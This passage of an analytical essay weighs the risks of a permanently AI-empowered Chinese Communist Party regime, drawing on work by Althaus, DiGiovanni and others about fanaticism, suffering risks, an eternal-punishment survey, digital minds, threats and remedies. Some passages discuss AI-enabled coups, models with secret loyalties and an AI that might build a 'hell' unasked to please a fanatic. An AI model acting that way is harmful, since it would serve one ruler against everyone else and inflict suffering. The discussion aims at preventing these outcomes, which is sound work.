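An AI company in control would come closest to the AI that serves one leader's wishes. Some contributors find this less alarming than control by either government, because the heads of the leading American companies have described attractive futures in detail. Sam Altman has long supported a universal basic income, and Dario Amodei writes about curing most diseases. One contributor concedes that this may be posturing. Nobody elects these executives, and a charter that a board can rewrite is weaker protection than a constitution. Company control might also be brief, since a government that saw a firm approaching superintelligence would have a strong reason to take it over.

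If several powers survived, no single set of values would cover the whole world. People could compare societies, and groups with different ideals could still bargain. However, each bloc might be as narrow internally as the Party's, and people who couldn't leave theirs would benefit little from diversity elsewhere. Competition between blocs would also preserve the risk of war. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill takes no position on whether a permanent balance of this kind would be good.

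Alexander thinks these comparisons matter less than people suppose. He argues that a singularity would create so much wealth that any ruler short of a sadist could let everyone live well. He would rather leave the remaining disputes to China's congress, the American constitution or Meta's corporate charter than accept a higher chance of extinction to choose between them. He may be right about that tradeoff, but his argument is much stronger for material needs than for moral mistakes that a contented ruler has no reason to notice.

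Governments also rarely face a choice between these worlds. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests that the usual choice is between China reaching AGI three to six months after the United States and reaching it six to twelve months after. Unless the United States gained a decisive advantage in that time, the Party could still use the technology at home a few months later.

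## How a locked-in party regime could cause or prevent suffering on a vast scale

Even a cruel Party regime that ruled China forever would probably not cause enough suffering to count as a suffering risk, unless it also controlled a vast population of digital minds or of animals on other planets. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering with just 1 percent of the reachable universe. Other powers might leave them alone because they would lose too much in an attack, or because they thought the suffering was none of their business, much as they leave North Korea alone today. China's territorial aims look more modest. They concern places it claims on historical grounds, and a Party that stopped there would stay far below the threshold for a suffering risk.

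### Punishing enemies

Governments usually punish opponents for a practical reason, such as frightening other people or extracting names. A ruler who wants to frighten people can stop once they are frightened enough, but one who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer may see no reason to stop. Althaus and colleagues write that the suffering in Stalin's Gulag and Mao's labour camps often seemed to exceed what any practical purpose required. DiGiovanni thinks the desire for retribution is too common in history to be a fluke, so it could well survive into the distant future.

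Technology could greatly multiply the harm. A regime that imprisons a million people for 50 years each inflicts 50 million years of imprisonment. A regime that ran a million digital prisoners at a thousand times human speed for a million years would inflict 20 million times as much. The comparison assumes that digital minds can suffer and that somebody in power would want to do this.

Regime security makes this kind of harm more likely mainly by removing people who could stop a cruel ruler, such as judges, rival politicians and soldiers who refuse orders. Ideological security can also lead a regime to keep finding new enemies. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new traitors. China went through one in the Cultural Revolution, and the label "hostile forces" is vague enough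 to allow another.

A party that only wants to stay in power gains nothing from hurting opponents who can no longer threaten it. Punishment on an astronomical scale would probably require a leader who valued suffering for its own sake, and AI that carried out that leader's wishes. People like this may be rare, though less so among leaders. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to occur together, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually eager to gain power and good at gaining it.

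The longer a regime lasts, the more chances it has to get a sadistic leader. If each new general secretary had a 1 percent chance of being a sadist, a party with 100 leaders would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. On this risk, a regime that keeps its power but lets its leaders' values change could be worse than one that permanently fixes fairly mild values, because an AI built to preserve the outlook of a pragmatic leadership might refuse to serve a sadist.

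### Fanaticism and today's Party

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a combination of three traits:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals, so that doubt itself seems evil
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemable "them"
- readiness to use any means, including brutal violence.

They think the most dangerous form needs all three. A Nazi who could weigh evidence might abandon Nazism, and someone who hates an outgroup but rejects violence will do much less damage.

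A dataset compiled to measure the harm fanatics have done covers 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. Fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst. The episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 95 percent of the deaths in the dataset, are also classified by type of regime and by motive.

| Classification | Deaths | Share |
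|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | not given | under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

Totalitarian regimes were responsible for about 138 million of the deaths that fanatics caused, so the two categories largely overlap. The researchers are not historians, and they acknowledge that many of their classifications are debatable. For example, they treat the Second World War as three atrocities. Counting it as one would change the ranking, but probably not the finding that fanatics caused most of the deaths.

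Counting only intentional killing matters more for China because it excludes the deadliest episode of Party rule, the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Rigid ideology helped to cause the famine, which killed about 30 million people, but Mao's government did not mean to starve them.

Althaus and colleagues classify only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. They think the Chinese Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with a pragmatic technocracy that lifted a billion people out of poverty. But they also consider it authoritarian and say it still enforces ideological conformity. They guess that only 5 to 25 percent of the Party's roughly 100 million members are true believers. A Pew analysis found that 40 percent of members believe in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

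The Party does not seem absolutely certain of its doctrine, since it has admitted capitalists, whom it once meant to re-educate. Its security texts are less reassuring, because they call for total victory over rival ideas and describe enemies who never rest. The leadership now treats much of this language as a tool of government, but an AI trained to take the texts literally might not. An authoritarian system can also become totalitarian more easily than a democracy can, because the ruler only has to strengthen existing controls.

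#### Values and political systems

Most writers on this subject worry about totalitarian political systems. Althaus and colleagues focus instead on what people want, partly because fanatics tend to create totalitarian systems rather than the other way round. Hitler set out his beliefs in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and Lenin and Mao were committed to revolutionary violence long before they governed.

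They also expect AI to make values more important. In the past, a person needed a state to kill millions, but someone with an obedient superintelligence might not. As technology improves, fewer bad things happen by accident. Hunger and infectious disease kill far fewer people than they did in 1800. If this continues, the state of the world will depend more and more on what powerful people want for its own sake. Better reasoning might not save us from a fanatic, because he may not want his beliefs corrected, and his idea of becoming a better person might be to become more zealous.

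In a locked-in regime, though, the political system helps determine whose values matter. In a country that holds elections, voters can remove a terrible leader, but a one-party state with an obedient AI army depends on how it chooses its leaders, and the Party has changed that method more than once. The present leadership's pragmatism is a good sign for the next decade, but we can infer little from it about the leaders of 2200 unless something requires them to be pragmatic too.

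### A survey on eternal punishment

The danger from vengeful rulers may depend partly on how common the desire for endless punishment is. To measure this, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 passed their checks for attention, honesty and consistency. One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

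They counted a respondent as a concerning case only if the person agreed with that statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most Chinese respondents did not follow a religion that teaches eternal damnation. People who supported creating hell also tended to score higher on sadism and several fanatical attitudes, though the correlations were modest.

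The data have serious problems. The samples came from online panels that do not represent whole populations, and the Chinese respondents came from a different recruitment company than many of the Western ones. Respondents were also often inconsistent. In Pakistan, where only 13 percent passed the checks, 51 percent of those who passed agreed that people should create hell, but only about 10 percent met all three conditions. Some respondents may only have wanted to express disapproval of evil people.

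One reader noticed that in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers replied that these data included people who were not paying attention, and that the figure was 10 percent after filtering. The reader answered that the Chinese respondents had apparently been less careful than the Western ones, so even their filtered sample was probably noisier.

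Althaus and colleagues' main defence is that careless people would rarely meet all three conditions. This is right for people who click at random, who would qualify only about 4 percent of the time, because three of the seven points on the agreement scale count as agreement and "forever" was one of 11 options. The researchers also report similar results with looser and stricter filters.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the 2,000 or so excluded people had been clicking at random, including them should have reduced a 20 percent share to about 10 percent. Since the share apparently stayed similar, many of them must have been doing something else, such as agreeing with whatever they read or answering sincerely despite failing a check. The survey is decent evidence that more than a handful of people will endorse eternal torture in a questionnaire, but poor evidence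 that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans.

The survey is even weaker evidence about China's rulers. Chinese citizens do not elect them, and the Party promotes officials for loyalty and competence, which could produce leaders who are less vengeful than the public or more ruthless. Respondents also give up nothing by ticking a box, while running a hell would use resources that a leader might want for something else. Public attitudes would matter more if leaders needed popular support, or if an AI were instructed to carry out what the people wanted.

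### Minds that nobody may speak for

A regime could also cause immense suffering without intending to. DiGiovanni suggests that a civilisation spread across many star systems might not only put digital minds to work but also run simulations of evolving life so detailed that the animals in them could feel pain. Settlers who loved nature might also seed other planets with wildlife and leave the animals to suffer from hunger, predators and disease.

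A party that put its own security first would have extra uses for digital minds. It might simulate its citizens to forecast protests, and a realistic enough simulation of a crackdown might contain people who suffer. The methods for keeping an AI's values fixed would also involve testing countless copies in simulated emergencies and resetting them. A reader of Althaus's earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, pointed out that the most effective way to align AIs might be to brainwash them or expose them to painful stimuli. Althaus agreed that this was possible. If it were true, the regime's security system would itself cause a great deal of suffering.

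In the same exchange, Althaus explained why he still worries more about deliberate cruelty. A selfish ruler does not care whether digital workers suffer, so people who do care can pay him to change his methods, but a fanatic who thinks the victims deserve their pain would refuse the money. For example, if switching to painless workers would reduce a government's output by 1 percent, and a charity would pay up to the value of 2 percent for the switch, a selfish ruler and the charity would both be better off with a payment of 1.5 percent.

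However, this trade needs a buyer, and under a party that allowed no independent organisation to become powerful, no charity inside the country could own 2 percent of the economy or bargain with the state. A scientist who discovered that the digital workers were in pain could write a report, but if those workers ran the factories and the police, officials might treat a public campaign as a threat to the economy and to their control. Foreigners could still make an offer if they knew about the suffering.

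For this to become a catastrophe, digital minds must be able to suffer, and preventing their suffering must be expensive or difficult. DiGiovanni points out that if painless minds are easy to design, the danger is small by default. The rulers must also be indifferent to the suffering. Other governments today are not much different in this respect, since democracies also have factory farms. But people in democracies can campaign against the farms, though they have had little success so far.

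### Threats and wars

Two powers that each prefer peace may still fight, and advanced AI could make the result much worse. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, considers threats one of the most plausible ways for the worst outcomes to arise. Someone making a threat chooses whatever the other side most wants to avoid. If a government cares about the welfare of digital minds, its enemy could create billions of them and threaten to torture them. The enemy may have to carry out some threats to make later ones credible, even if it doesn't enjoy torture.

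Althaus and colleagues go through five causes of war that political scientists have identified, and argue that fanaticism makes four of them worse:

- leaders overestimate their chances of winning
- they treat some issue as sacred and refuse to compromise over it
- the people who decide on war do not bear its costs
- neither side can make promises that the other believes.

A pragmatic party could still have trouble with the last three. It can bargain over tariffs, but it doesn't let foreigners question its rule. Its leaders would be safer in a war than its soldiers. Promises are also hard to believe when no court can enforce them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

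Fixed values could make the Party's promises more credible. If its AI were built to respect a border permanently, and foreigners could verify this, a treaty might be safer than one that depended on the next leader. But fixed values would also remove the hope that an opponent will become less hostile. During the Cold War, Western governments could wait for Soviet leaders to change. A country that expected a permanently hostile rival to grow stronger would have more reason to attack early.

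Wars between such powers would be most likely if they were similarly strong and attack remained possible. Unbeatable defences would prevent invasions, but a power with such defences could still threaten to torture minds on its own territory, and nobody could rescue them.

### What stable rule might prevent

Some of these dangers come from having many independent powers, and a permanent Party regime could reduce them if it were strong enough. A single world government could not fight another great power, and with no rival to outpace, it would be freer to test AI carefully for safety and to use digital workers that did not suffer. A Party that ruled only China would reduce these dangers much less. A permanent dictatorship among democracies might also leave the world less peaceful than if China had democratised, because there is strong evidence that democracies rarely fight each other, though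 only weak evidence that they are more peaceful in general.

The Party might also stop smaller groups from doing terrible things. In a free and very rich civilisation, a sect could take its own AI to a distant star and live by its own rules, which might include torturing unbelievers. Political freedom would make it easier for the sect to leave, and strong defences would make the sect harder to stop. A government that let nobody organise independently would probably not let the sect go.

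The Party's atheism could help too. Hell is central to Christianity and Islam, which together have about 4.4 billion followers, and Althaus and colleagues consider religious fanaticism more worrying than the secular kind. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people build a hell, and most believers would regard the idea as blasphemy. They worry that a confused minority might want to make scripture come true, or that an AI designed to please a fanatic might do so unasked. A government without a doctrine of damnation avoids the most obvious version of this danger. But Stalin and Mao filled their camps without such a doctrine, and if the survey is roughly right, atheists can want eternal punishment too.

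A regime powerful enough to stop any sect from inflicting suffering on a vast scale could also stop anyone from ending such suffering if the regime itself inflicted it. Whether a stable Party regime would reduce expected suffering therefore depends heavily on the small chance that someone who wanted to cause suffering would gain control of it. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. If the future at stake is large enough, an increase from 0.1 percent to 1 percent could add more expected suffering than the regime would avert by preventing wars.

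### Remedies and their costs

Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, compares the causes of vast suffering to risk factors in medicine, which are far more dangerous in combination. A vengeful ruler without advanced technology can cause only limited suffering, and so can an indifferent ruler whose citizens are free to object. This is a reason to keep several factors fairly low rather than try to eliminate one. Most proposed remedies target one factor each, and many would be worth considering even if the Party were not a special concern.

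The most direct remedy is to keep the most powerful AI away from dangerous rulers. Companies could protect their model weights against theft, and governments could restrict the sale of advanced chips, much as controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Althaus and colleagues favour both. They find mixed results from American chip controls in the case of DeepSeek. The company nearly caught up through better algorithms, but its founder still described computing power as a constraint. Chip controls delay progress, which helps only if someone uses the extra time, and they also raise tensions and encourage China to build its own chips.

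Preventing AI-enabled coups would reduce the chance that one malevolent person takes control. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for secret loyalties and avoid giving a few executives exclusive access to the strongest systems. The Politburo might also want safeguards to protect its collective leadership, but these would also protect the regime against people trying to replace it with something better.

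Agreements between powers could deal with threats and torture directly. Althaus and colleagues suggest that the most important rule for a future with advanced AI might be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any sentient being against its will. A pragmatic Party could accept this without giving up much, because it would not have to hold elections or tolerate dissent. The main difficulty would be verification, because inspectors would need to see what was running on the regime's computers. Baumann suggests international conventions against using AI to make threats, and research on *surrogate goals*. An AI with a surrogate goal would care about something harmless, such as the destruction of a particular pile of worthless crystals, as much as it cares about torture. An enemy might then threaten the crystals instead of threatening torture, and nobody would suffer if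 it carried out the threat.

Developers could also try to give AI systems principles that favour compassion and humility, and test them for fanatical traits before release. Althaus and colleagues doubt that removing hateful books from the training data would work, and warn that it would let developers censor whatever they disliked. Chinese developers could test for fanatical traits without first accepting democracy. But even if the Party had no wish to torture anyone, it would be wary of an AI that could refuse its ruler's orders.

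Teaching an AI to care about suffering also creates a risk that an error will make it cause suffering instead. DiGiovanni recalls a bug at OpenAI that made a language model maximise the outputs people disliked instead of minimising them. The same mistake would be far worse in a powerful AI that paid close attention to suffering than in one that ignored it.

The main objection to this line of thought is that describing China as the danger could make the danger worse. If American leaders believe that a Chinese lead means permanent tyranny, they will accept more risk to stay ahead, and each side will have less time to make its systems safe. Chinese leaders, who already believe that foreigners want to overthrow them, will take American efforts to contain them as proof. War would be worse still. A rough count by Althaus and colleagues suggests that more than 70 percent of major revolutions between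 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. Few governments today are truly fanatical, so such upheaval might well replace some of them with crueller ones.

The objection applies most strongly to chip controls aimed at China. These look worst if the present Party is as pragmatic as Althaus and colleagues believe, because they antagonise a government that might have kept an agreement. The objection applies much less to protecting model weights, preventing coups at home and training AI to refuse cruel orders, which can be done without accusing anyone and would also help if the tyrant were American.
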